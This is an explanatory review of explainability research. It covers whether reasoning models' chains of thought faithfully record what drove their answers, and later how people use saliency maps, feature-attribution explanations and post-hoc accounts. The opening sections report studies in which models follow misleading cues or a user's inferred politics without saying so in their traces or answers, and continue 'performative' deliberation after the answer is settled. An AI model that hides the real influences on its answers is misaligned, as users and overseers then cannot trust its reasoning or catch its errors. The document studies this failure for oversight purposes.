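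Young also ran a simpler keyword count separately on the traces and on the final answers that users read. About 87.5% of the traces contained a word connected with the cue, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. The word lists are crude. They miss paraphrases, and they include "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in a long trace for other reasons. Young takes the gap to suggest that the models suppress what they have recognised, but answers to multiple-choice questions are short and can omit the cue without any suppression.

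*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a follow-up to that count, sorted 10,506 answers that had followed a misleading cue. In 55.4% of them, only the trace contained a keyword related to the cue, and in another 11.8%, neither the trace nor the answer did. Someone who read only the answer would therefore have found no sign of the cue in about two-thirds of cases.

Cues in real use are rarely as blunt as a professor's opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with hints about a user's leanings. In one scenario, the model was asked about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and was also given signs of the user's politics. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw emails, notes or browsing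 history. They counted a trace as disclosing the preference's influence only if it recorded a decision to fit the answer to the preference, because a model can mention a preference in its trace and then follow it without saying so.

All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the cue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time, so they hadn't simply missed the preference. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same two patterns, which makes the comparisons more reliable than the absolute rates. The comparisons also suggest that a trace is least likely to record an influence the user didn't type in, which is also the hardest kind for the user to notice.

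### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

The hint test finds causes missing from a trace, but a trace could also contain steps that have no effect because the answer is already settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps by cutting traces off at successive points and trying to predict the final answer in three ways. They used a probe (a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations), made the model answer at once, and had a second language model read the trace so far and name the option the first had settled on, if any. When the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the researchers call the reasoning in between "performative", because it reads like deliberation about a question the first model has effectively answered.

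The mismatch depended heavily on how difficult the questions were. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader caught up only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they then improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose, so zero means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged noticeably behind the probe even on the hard questions.

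Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show the contrast. When the model was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe could predict its answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still started the trace by writing that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. In the other trace, the model had to work out what a line of Python 3 code prints. The probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model began to consider the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction shifted at about the same point.

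An expression of doubt in a trace, such as "wait", is also some evidence that the answer was unsettled, though such doubts also appear in confident traces. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step in those traces and 0.045 in the others. The researchers found no consistent order between the internal shift and the written doubt.

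A probe can find information that the model isn't using or has merely read in its own text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether an analysis of computer code contained particular reasoning steps. The probes did very well, but so did classifiers given only the text. *Reasoning Theater* is less open to this objection, because its probes could predict the answer before the text revealed it, and the model's own forced answers supported the same conclusion. Stopping DeepSeek-R1's traces once the probe was 95% confident also cut token use on MMLU by 68% while keeping 97% of the accuracy, so the text after that point can't have mattered much to most answers.

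### Replacing the trace with dots

A more direct way to test whether a trace affects the model's answer is to alter the trace. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

The bluntest version of this test replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace was contributing something; otherwise, the model didn't need it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tried this with small and medium-sized open models, on traces that had already failed the hint test. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed. The highest figure among these models was 60%, for Llama-3.2-3B when black squares marked the suggested option. With two larger models, the figure reached 72%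 for black squares but was close to zero in nearly all cases where metadata revealed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. This standard is generous because a trace can affect an answer and still leave out where a number came from, as with the false 32 cm in the triangle example. The test can also be too strict, because the hint is still in the question when the dots replace the trace. A model that used its trace the first time could get the same answer directly from the hint the second time.

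They also tried unlearning, which leaves the text alone and trains the model to lose the content of one step. If the model then gives a different answer when it responds without a trace, the step evidently matched something the model relied on. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that this test could assess contained such a step. Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, did better on the dots test and worse on unlearning. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the dots test checks whether the written text mattered on this occasion, while unlearning checks whether the knowledge in a step is stored in the weights behind the answer. A model can therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on which test a researcher picks.

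### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava used these results to argue more broadly against the hint test. They would describe many traces that fail it as incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a network spreads its computation over many units and any short account in words has to leave most of it out. Similarly, a woman who says she chose a restaurant for its food may not mention that a friend recommended it, but her account can still be accurate.

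To separate the two, they generated 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. They reasoned that if the model had merely shortened its account, some traces should mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance was close to 0.9 with 16 traces for Gemma-3-4b but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. When the hint was metadata or black squares, the chance hardly rose for any of the three models as k increased.

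The 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds, because a user normally sees only one trace. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89, but a single trace would leave the professor out 87% of the time. The flat line for the other hints could also reflect a very low chance of a mention, rather than the different mechanism Zaman and Srivastava suggest. A chance of one in a thousand per trace would give less than a 2% chance of any mention after 16 attempts.

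Their stronger evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into a part that goes directly from the question to the answer and a part that passes through the trace. Let x be the question without the hint, x_h the question with it, and c and c_h the traces that the model generates for each. If p is the probability of the hinted option, then:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

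indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted option normally has a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the trace written without it raises the probability to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 points. Removing the hint but supplying the trace written with it gives 35%, so the indirect effect is 25 points. This indirect effect must come through the wording of the trace, because the hint itself is not in the prompt.

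Zaman and Srivastava applied this to traces that don't mention the hint. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So these traces are not mere decoration that a model adds to a decision it has already made. The hint changes the argument, and the argument then helps to change the answer. (Their judge was poor at spotting mentions, catching only 31% of them, but the results of the dots and unlearning tests held up when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.)

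This is a good reply to the claim that traces play no part in producing answers, but it is less help to a user who wants to know why the model chose C. If a trace argues for C on chemical grounds but would have argued for B had the professor preferred B, it has influenced the answer and still misleads the reader about what decided it. Whether one calls the trace unfaithful or incomplete, it omits the professor's preference, which is the cause the user most needed to know about.

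### When the model needs the written steps

The strongest argument that traces reflect a model's computation comes from hard problems. Someone multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper has to write down partial results, which leave a fairly reliable record of how she got the product. If a model can't reach an answer without intermediate text, that text must be part of the computation. DeepSeek-R1's results on GPQA Diamond are consistent with this, as are those of its smaller relatives, whose answers to the easier MMLU questions became predictable later in the trace. Such a trace can be useful even if it leaves out a good deal of the computation.

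It is uncertain how long this will hold, because which tasks are hard depends on the model. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman (2026) quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Because the model can complete those tasks without written steps, any steps it does write are no longer guaranteed to have contributed to its answer.

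### What a user may infer

If a Grad-CAM heatmap of an X-ray is concentrated on the hospital's logo in the corner, a user has fair reason to suspect that the score depended on the logo, and to test this by covering it. If a Guided Backpropagation map neatly traces the ribs, she learns little, because the same network with random weights might produce the same map. Unless the program names its method, she can't tell which case applies. Even a good map doesn't show how the network used the highlighted region.

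If a trace describes a cue as decisive, the cue probably did matter and is worth checking. A trace that omits a cue is weaker evidence that the cue didn't matter. How weak depends on the acknowledgement rate, which is the share of swayed answers whose traces mention the cue. Suppose a cue sways 30 answers in 100, and only the traces of swayed answers ever mention it. If the acknowledgement rate is 70%, 79 traces will omit the cue, and 9 of those will belong to swayed answers. A user who finds no mention of the cue can then lower her estimate of the chance that it swayed the answer from 30% to 11%. At the 25% rate that Chen and colleagues reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, her estimate falls only to 24%.

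The steps are more likely to have contributed to the answer when the question is hard for the model, but users can seldom tell which questions are hard for it. Users can't judge this from the length of a trace either, as the three passes through the options for "New World Order" show. Even a trace that matches the computation perfectly can record bad reasoning. In one of the code analyses that Li and colleagues studied, the model wrote that hidden characters would make a program underestimate how much memory it needed. Three language models acting as a jury all accepted the analysis, although they had been given the correct answer. Two human reviewers rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same character.

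A summary of a trace justifies less confidence about how the model reasoned than the trace itself does. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may drop the original's hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. That would remove expressions of doubt, which were a modest sign of real uncertainty, at least in DeepSeek-R1's traces. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the answer, so it cannot have contributed to it. It may still contain a sound argument, which the user can check, but it gives her little reason to believe that the model reached its answer that way.

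## Do saliency maps inform people about a model or persuade them that it is right?

A saliency map informs people if it helps them predict what a model will do or notice when it is wrong. It persuades them if they merely accept more of the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Even a map that passes the sanity checks could do either, so experiments with people are needed to find out which it does.

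*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, nearly all of them experiments. It includes only studies that measured what people did with the maps, not those that just asked for opinions. Of these studies, 47 compared working with maps to working without them.

| Result in at least one condition or measure | Studies (out of 47) |
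|---|---|
| Maps improved performance | 26 (55.3%) |
| Maps made no difference | 33 (70.2%) |
| Maps harmed performance | 14 (29.8%) |

The numbers add up to more than 47 because one study can have several results. They also don't measure the size of the effects, since a study counts as a harm whether maps did damage in one condition or in all of them. Müller did not exclude weak studies, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis. The table is good evidence that maps have no dependable effect, but it doesn't show their average effect.

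Müller also found signs of persuasion. When a map highlights an informative part of the picture, people tend to infer that the AI is right. She cites five publications in which maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one of these, Cau and colleagues found that maps made people agree more when the AI was unsure and less when it was confident. In another, Nguyen and colleagues gave lay people very difficult pictures of similar-looking animals, and maps made their answers worse. Müller suspects that the map led people who didn't recognise the animal to accept the AI's mistake.

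Better maps don't reliably solve this problem. Chu and colleagues had people estimate the ages of faces and found that they were just as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones. This suggests that the content of the normal maps contributed little to their accuracy, since distorted maps work much like placebo explanations. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed, easily interpreted maps could be a disadvantage, because people then agreed with the AI whether or not it was right.

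### Why the results are so mixed

Müller's main explanation is that a map shows where the important pixels are, so it helps only when people need to know that. Three experiments by Colin and colleagues illustrate this best. In all three, people had to predict the AI's output. Maps helped when the AI relied on a bias in its training data, and they helped people learn how it told two similar kinds of leaf apart. But when the AI kept confusing two similar species of fox, maps didn't help people predict its choice. Müller thinks this was because the maps looked almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

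The same pattern runs through the rest of the review.

| What people had to do | Usual effect of maps |
|---|---|
| Detect that a model relies on a bias | Helpful, with the most consistent evidence |
| Learn how a model tells similar classes apart | Helpful in two studies |
| Understand why a model confuses similar classes | No help |
| Classify everyday objects, birds, medical scans or sonar images | Little or no help |
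| Learn to classify images, with maps as feedback during training | Helpful in later tests |

Even where maps work best, they have limits. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, maps made people less likely to recommend a biased model for sale but didn't lead them to reject it fully. In the later study, maps helped when the model relied on a misleading association in the training data. They didn't help when the researchers had mislabelled the training data or reset some of the model's weights. In those cases, people mostly ignored the maps and relied on the predicted labels. Balayn and colleagues found that maps can also mislead professional developers, some of whom stopped looking for further faults once a few maps had shown them an apparent problem.

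Whether a map helps also depends on whether the AI is right. Maps help people judge the AI mainly when it is wrong, because a strange map can expose the mistake. They help people judge the picture itself only when the AI is right, because then the highlights direct them to the relevant part. A doctor reading a scan is judging the picture, but she doesn't know beforehand whether the AI is right. The map is therefore most useful to her when she could simply have accepted the AI's answer.

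The medical studies fit this account. Maps usually didn't help doctors classify images. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, maps improved diagnoses when the disease was present but led physicians to diagnose it when it was absent. Jungmann and colleagues found that maps alone didn't improve diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy rose when doctors also saw the AI's prediction and a confidence score, but the prediction and score may have caused the improvement. Famiglini and colleagues found that radiologists looking for bone fractures did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones, though only the more experienced radiologists benefited from the detail. Müller searched the literature in February 2024, so her review covers only medical systems that researchers had tested by then.

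Saliency maps also work better when one distinct object determines the answer than when the answer depends on the whole scene or on how several objects relate. A heatmap can mark a lighthouse, but it's hard to see what it should mark to show that a room is untidy.

Some of the apparent benefits come from weak comparisons. Kim and colleagues showed people four possible answers under neutral names such as "class 1", each with its own map. People did better than chance, as expected, because only the maps distinguished the options. When researchers compare people who have maps with the AI working alone, the people usually do no better. Other kinds of explanation, such as similar example images, mostly beat saliency maps, but this result needs some caution because researchers often design these comparisons to promote a new method.

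### Predicting whether a network will find a cat

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested how much people learn about a classifier from its saliency maps. They recruited 64 people with a technical background and deliberately used a classifier that was less accurate than the best available at the time.

Each participant predicted whether the classifier would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. The classifier was right about six of the 14, missed an animal in four, and reported one that wasn't there in the other four. For each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the classifier's results, half of which were correct. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the classifier's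 score back through the network to the pixels. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples. Each correct prediction earned them an extra £0.50.

People who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045). The difference amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per person over 14 photographs.

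| Strategy or group | Correct predictions out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Assume that the classifier is always right | 6 (42.9%) |
| Participants without maps | 7.7 (55.1%) |
| Participants with maps | 8.5 (60.7%) |
| Always predict that the classifier will report the animal | 10 (71.4%) |

Someone who gave the same answer every time would have beaten the average participant in both groups. Participants didn't know that this would work, although the classifier had reported the animal in nine of every 12 examples. They seem to have relied heavily on what they themselves saw in the images. Across both groups, they expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. They predicted its correct results well (79.4%), but did worse than chance on its false alarms (46.9%) and its misses (36.7%).

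The maps did change what people paid attention to. Participants named the features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of those features were things a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or colour. This shift could mislead people if the classifier fails because a photograph is too dark, since a map can't highlight a property of the whole image. Maps also usually highlight very little when the classifier misses an animal. They can't mark something that isn't in the picture, such as a horse's hidden legs, though a person can see that the legs are hidden.

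People with maps were no more confident in their predictions than people without them. The experiment therefore found a little learning and no sign of persuasion. However, persuasion was less likely here than with an ordinary AI assistant, because participants did not see the AI's answer for the photograph they were judging and so could not be persuaded to accept it.

### Comparing the map with the one you would have drawn

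According to the theory of Yang and colleagues, people use a map by comparing it with maps they would have drawn themselves. They begin by assuming that the AI will classify the picture as they would. They then compare its map with the one they would draw to justify each possible answer, and the better the match for an answer, the more they expect the AI to have given it. Bayes' rule turns this into a formula:

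P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) ÷ Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the picture, e is the AI's map and c is a possible answer. P(c | x) is how likely people think that answer is before they see the map. The sum in the denominator runs over all the possible answers c′. The remaining term measures how well the map fits the answer:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

The similarity is 1 if the AI's map and the person's own map highlight the same areas in the same proportions, and 0 if they don't overlap. The parameter λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts against an answer.

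Suppose a photograph shows a husky in a harness on snow, and the AI must choose between "husky" and "wolf". (The numbers here are invented, with λ set to 4.) Without a saliency map, a viewer is 80% sure that the AI chose "husky". She would highlight the head and body to justify "husky", and the head and snow to justify "wolf".

| | Head | Body | Snow | Similarity to her "husky" map | Similarity to her "wolf" map | Her belief that the AI chose "husky" |
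|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | – | – | – | – | – | 80% |
| AI's map highlights the snow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 19% |
| AI's map highlights the body | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 99% |

For the map that highlights the snow, the fit with "husky" is exp(−4), or 0.018, and the fit with "wolf" is exp(−4 × 0.29), or 0.31. The factor λ cancels out. Her belief in "husky" is then 0.8 × 0.018 ÷ (0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 0.31), or 19%, so she now doubts that the AI's label matches hers. Maps expose biases in this way. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies didn't. People trusted the classifier less after they saw its maps.

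The map that highlights the body makes her almost certain that the AI chose "husky". Suppose she is right, but the AI reacted to the harness, because the huskies in its training pictures were pulling sledges. The map looks the same as it would if the AI had recognised the dog's coat. It gives her good reason to believe that the AI answered "husky", but little reason to believe that it can recognise one. If she then sees a wolf in a tracking harness, she will wrongly expect the AI to answer "wolf" rather than "husky".

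It would be worse if the AI had mistaken the husky's grey coat for a wolf's. The map would still highlight the body, and she would be 99% sure of the wrong answer. The formula compares only the locations of the highlights, so it can't correct her when the AI uses the right part of the image but misclassifies it. The confusion between the two fox species was probably one such case.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on their 89 images. Sixty-five people drew maps for the true label and 72 drew them for the alternative. Other people predicted which of two labels the AI had chosen, 41 without its maps and 46 with them. The formula's predictions closely matched the answers of the people who saw maps, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Some of this agreement arises because the formula starts from the answers of the people who saw no maps. But it predicted better than those answers alone (p =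 0.006), so comparing the maps improved its predictions.

On average, maps made people's predictions 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The effect varied a lot between images, and on 33 of the 89, people predicted less accurately with the map than without it.

### Convincing highlights for a wrong answer

People also use saliency maps to decide whether to accept an answer. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied this with text, where the maps highlight words instead of pixels. A language model answered questions about short passages, and 136 people judged whether its answers were right. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers, without knowing the proportion.

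One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives it as "Khagan", but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The highlighted words included "posthumously declared", which come just before the wrong answer in the text. A reader looking for something that happened after his death could easily find this convincing.

Pafla and colleagues compared highlights from two machine methods, integrated gradients and a version of LRP adapted to language models, with words that other people had highlighted. Another group saw only the AI's answer highlighted in the passage, and another saw no highlights. Participants believed that any highlights they saw came from the AI.

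| Highlights | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (80.8%) |
| None | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| Adapted LRP | 87 of 120 (72.5%) |
| Words chosen by people | 92 of 128 (71.9%) |
| Only the AI's answer | 86 of 120 (71.7%) |

These differences were not statistically significant, and with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the study was too small to find or rule out modest effects. Its clearest result is that people often accepted the AI's mistakes. Across all the groups, including some that saw written explanations, they accepted 261 of 544 wrong answers (48%), compared with 515 of 544 right ones (95%).

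People rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from integrated gradients on a five-point scale, but they were no better at judging answers with them. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the less helpful highlights made people check the text more carefully. People did spend longer with those highlights, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to make fewer correct judgements (r = −0.38). This is partly due to the study's design, because distrust helps people judge correctly when half of the answers are wrong.

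Pafla and colleagues suggest that people have an "explanation confirmation bias", meaning that they approve of highlights that match the words they would have chosen themselves. The researchers noticed the same habit in themselves while preparing the study. Yang and colleagues' theory describes a similar comparison, but there people use it to guess the AI's answer rather than to judge the quality of an explanation. The evidence for the bias is that participants rated the human highlights as better than those from integrated gradients only when the answers were right. This evidence is fairly indirect, since nobody recorded which words the participants would have highlighted.

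### Explanations that make checking cheap

People do not always accept a wrong answer when it comes with an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, they have little reason to do it.

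Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns the user 50 cents. If she always accepts its answer, she earns an average of 40 cents. If she checks and always ends up with the correct answer, she earns 50 cents. So checking is worthwhile only if she values the effort at less than 10 cents. An explanation could make checking worthwhile by making it easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with a total of 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The mazes were 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Some people saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze, or read the path as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

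The table compares how often people accepted the AI's wrong suggestions. A positive difference means they did this more often in the first condition. The differences are estimates on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not percentage points. If the interval includes zero, the study found no clear difference.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit only, compared with highlighted path | 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
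| Exit only, compared with highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Exit only, compared with highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path, compared with highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path, compared with highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent, compared with 50 cents | 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

In the smallest mazes, people could easily find the way out themselves, so the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest, following the path was much less work than solving the maze, and people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues found the same benefit in the study that varied the bonus. The written directions described the same path but were tedious to follow, and people who read them relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who saw no path.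 Higher pay also made people more careful, which fits the theory.

In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people will reject a wrong answer when the mistake is obvious.

These results are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they don't transfer easily to saliency maps. The highlighted path is a complete argument for the suggested exit, and anyone can check it by seeing whether it crosses a wall. It would be just as good an argument if the AI had found the exit in a different way. The simulated AI also never produced a convincing path to a wrong exit, whereas a real saliency map can look sensible when the model is wrong, as the highlights for Genghis Khan's title did.

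For some questions, a saliency map does make checking easy. If a map of a wolf photograph highlights only the snow, a glance is enough to raise doubts about the classifier. Maps can also help when it is hard to know where to look. In a study covered by Müller's review, Puri and colleagues found that one kind of map helped experienced chess players choose their moves, while two others made them play worse by highlighting too many or too few positions.

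Müller also cites several studies in which maps slowed people down or overloaded them. A heatmap over a shadow on a lung may help a radiologist find the shadow sooner. She still has to decide whether it is a tumour, and the map doesn't help her find tumours it leaves unmarked.

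## Do people who see an explanation understand the model as well as they think?

The experiments with saliency maps mostly measured what people could do with an explanation, and seldom what they thought they had learned from it. A person may fail to understand a model, fail to notice that she doesn't understand it, or believe a false account of it, and each can happen without the others. For example, one user of a spam filter might say she has no idea how it works, and be right. Another might be sure she knows, but mispredict half of its decisions. A third might think the filter reacts to the word "free", when it actually reacts to a list of senders. If those senders use the word in nearly every message and nobody else does, she will predict almost every decision correctly and still be wrong about how the filter works.

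### Rating a zip before and after explaining it

Psychologists have a standard way of catching people who don't notice that they don't understand something. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) introduced it together with the term "illusion of explanatory depth", and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the steps:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
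2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answer a question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

People rated their understanding higher before they wrote the explanations than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

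Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely reasons people overestimate their understanding. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have just seen. They mistake being able to name a thing's visible parts for knowing how those parts work. They struggle to say what a complete explanation would contain, so they don't notice when theirs is incomplete. And few people get much practice explaining mechanisms. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. For example, someone who asks how her new Bluetooth speaker works wants to know how to pair it with her phone, not how it uses short-range radio waves.

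AI may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that illusions of deep understanding will grow as access becomes easier. This prediction is not an experimental result.

A fall in the ratings can also have more than one cause. Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that people lower their ratings of how well they understand something even after trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon (*Broad effects of shallow understanding*). Someone who has just struggled to explain how a zip works may become more modest about everything, so a lower rating doesn't prove that she has found a particular gap in her knowledge.

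### The same test with loan decisions

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to explainable AI. For a fictional platform on which private individuals lend each other money, they trained a random forest (a model that takes a majority vote among decision trees, here 100) to predict the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, coloured to show how far each of seven features had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The display resembles a saliency map, but colours table cells instead of pixels. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points, counted from a starting value of 32%.

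These numbers are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the things that contributed to it. To compute them, one starts with the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and notes how much each changes the expected prediction. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of revealing the features.

A made-up example with two features shows what this leaves out. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

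| Applicant | Predicted risk, simple model | Predicted risk, interacting model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, rural | 52% | 52% |
| Self-employed, urban | 32% | 12% |
| Employee, rural | 32% | 12% |
| Employee, urban | 12% | 52% |
| Average | 32% | 32% |
| Shapley values for the first applicant | +10 and +10 | +10 and +10 |

In the simple model, each feature adds 10 points, whichever is revealed first. In the interacting model, the first feature revealed adds nothing, because the average risk is still 32% among both self-employed and rural applicants. The second adds 20 points, so each feature adds an average of 10 over the two orders. If the first applicant moved to a town, her risk would fall to 32% in the simple model and to 12% in the interacting one, but nobody could tell which from the colours in her row.

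Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 107 crowd workers and 40 people from a university mailing list. A moderator supervised the mailing-list group by video. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 1 meant they could name the features, 4 meant they knew the features' relative importance, and 7 meant they knew the exact effect of each value and how the features might interact. Only the crowd workers first studied the predictions without colours. Everyone then explored the coloured table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, took an eight-question test, and saw their results.

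| Average rating of own understanding after | Crowd workers | Supervised group |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the predictions alone | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing an account of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Six of the eight test questions asked which of five ranges the model's prediction fell in, and the other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers. The crowd workers averaged 2.66 and the supervised group 2.85, so they had learned only a little. After seeing their results, the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had before they saw any explanation.

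Writing the account led 48% of the supervised group to lower their rating, but only 25% of the crowd workers, whose average rating hardly changed. The crowd workers spent 6.7 minutes writing, and the supervised group spent 10.9. Asking users to explain a model to themselves probably corrects only those who make a serious attempt. A disappointing mark, however, led people in both groups to lower their ratings.

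Six of the supervised participants also thought aloud, which gives some idea of where the false confidence came from. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of the other features, then came across an applicant who contradicted this. Others remembered part of a pattern, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but overlooked another feature that mattered. Some assumed that a feature must always affect the prediction in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't.

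The experiment does not show how much of the illusion the explanations caused. Crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 without any explanations. Their ratings rose by 0.42 after they saw some, but part of that rise may be due to the extra time they spent with the model. Nobody took the test before seeing the colours, so the experiment can't show whether the colours improved people's predictions. The test was also strict, because a person who claims to know only the relative importance of the features could miss by a range without having overrated their understanding. Crowd workers' answers were off by 1.22 ranges on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so part of the final drop in their ratings may be disappointment at a low mark.

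Other studies give some support to the general pattern. In the user studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations tended to raise people's ratings of their own understanding but had mixed effects on their tested understanding. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a study in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. Explanations don't always create this illusion, though, since the saliency maps in the cat-and-horse experiment didn't make people more confident in their predictions.

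### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Chromik and colleagues' participants had to work out for themselves how the model behaved in general. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked whether people notice when an explanation doesn't contain the information they want. They used two simple models whose workings anyone can inspect, a logistic regression and a decision tree. The explanations were therefore accurate, so any misunderstanding came from how people read them.

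The 200 participants saw four kinds of explanation: the model's architecture, a decision surface (a picture of which inputs receive which label), a list of how important each feature is, and a counterfactual explanation. For each kind, they judged one statement about something the explanation conveyed and one about something it left unspecified. The correct response to the second statement was to recognise that the explanation gave no basis for it.

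A true counterfactual explanation can easily leave someone with a false belief about the model. Suppose a bank requires a score of 50 and an applicant has 48. Each additional £1,000 of income would add one point, and an old default lowered her score by 30. The counterfactual explanation would be that she would have got the loan with £2,000 more income, because this is the smallest change that suffices. She might well conclude that income counted most against her, although the default took away fifteen times as many points as she was short.

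People understood the feature importances and decision surfaces best, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from them most readily. They found the counterfactuals and the architecture harder to understand but were less likely to over-interpret them. Each explanation came with only one statement about information it didn't specify, so some of this difference may depend on how tempting that statement was. The result still counts against the assumption that explanations are safer when they are easier to read.

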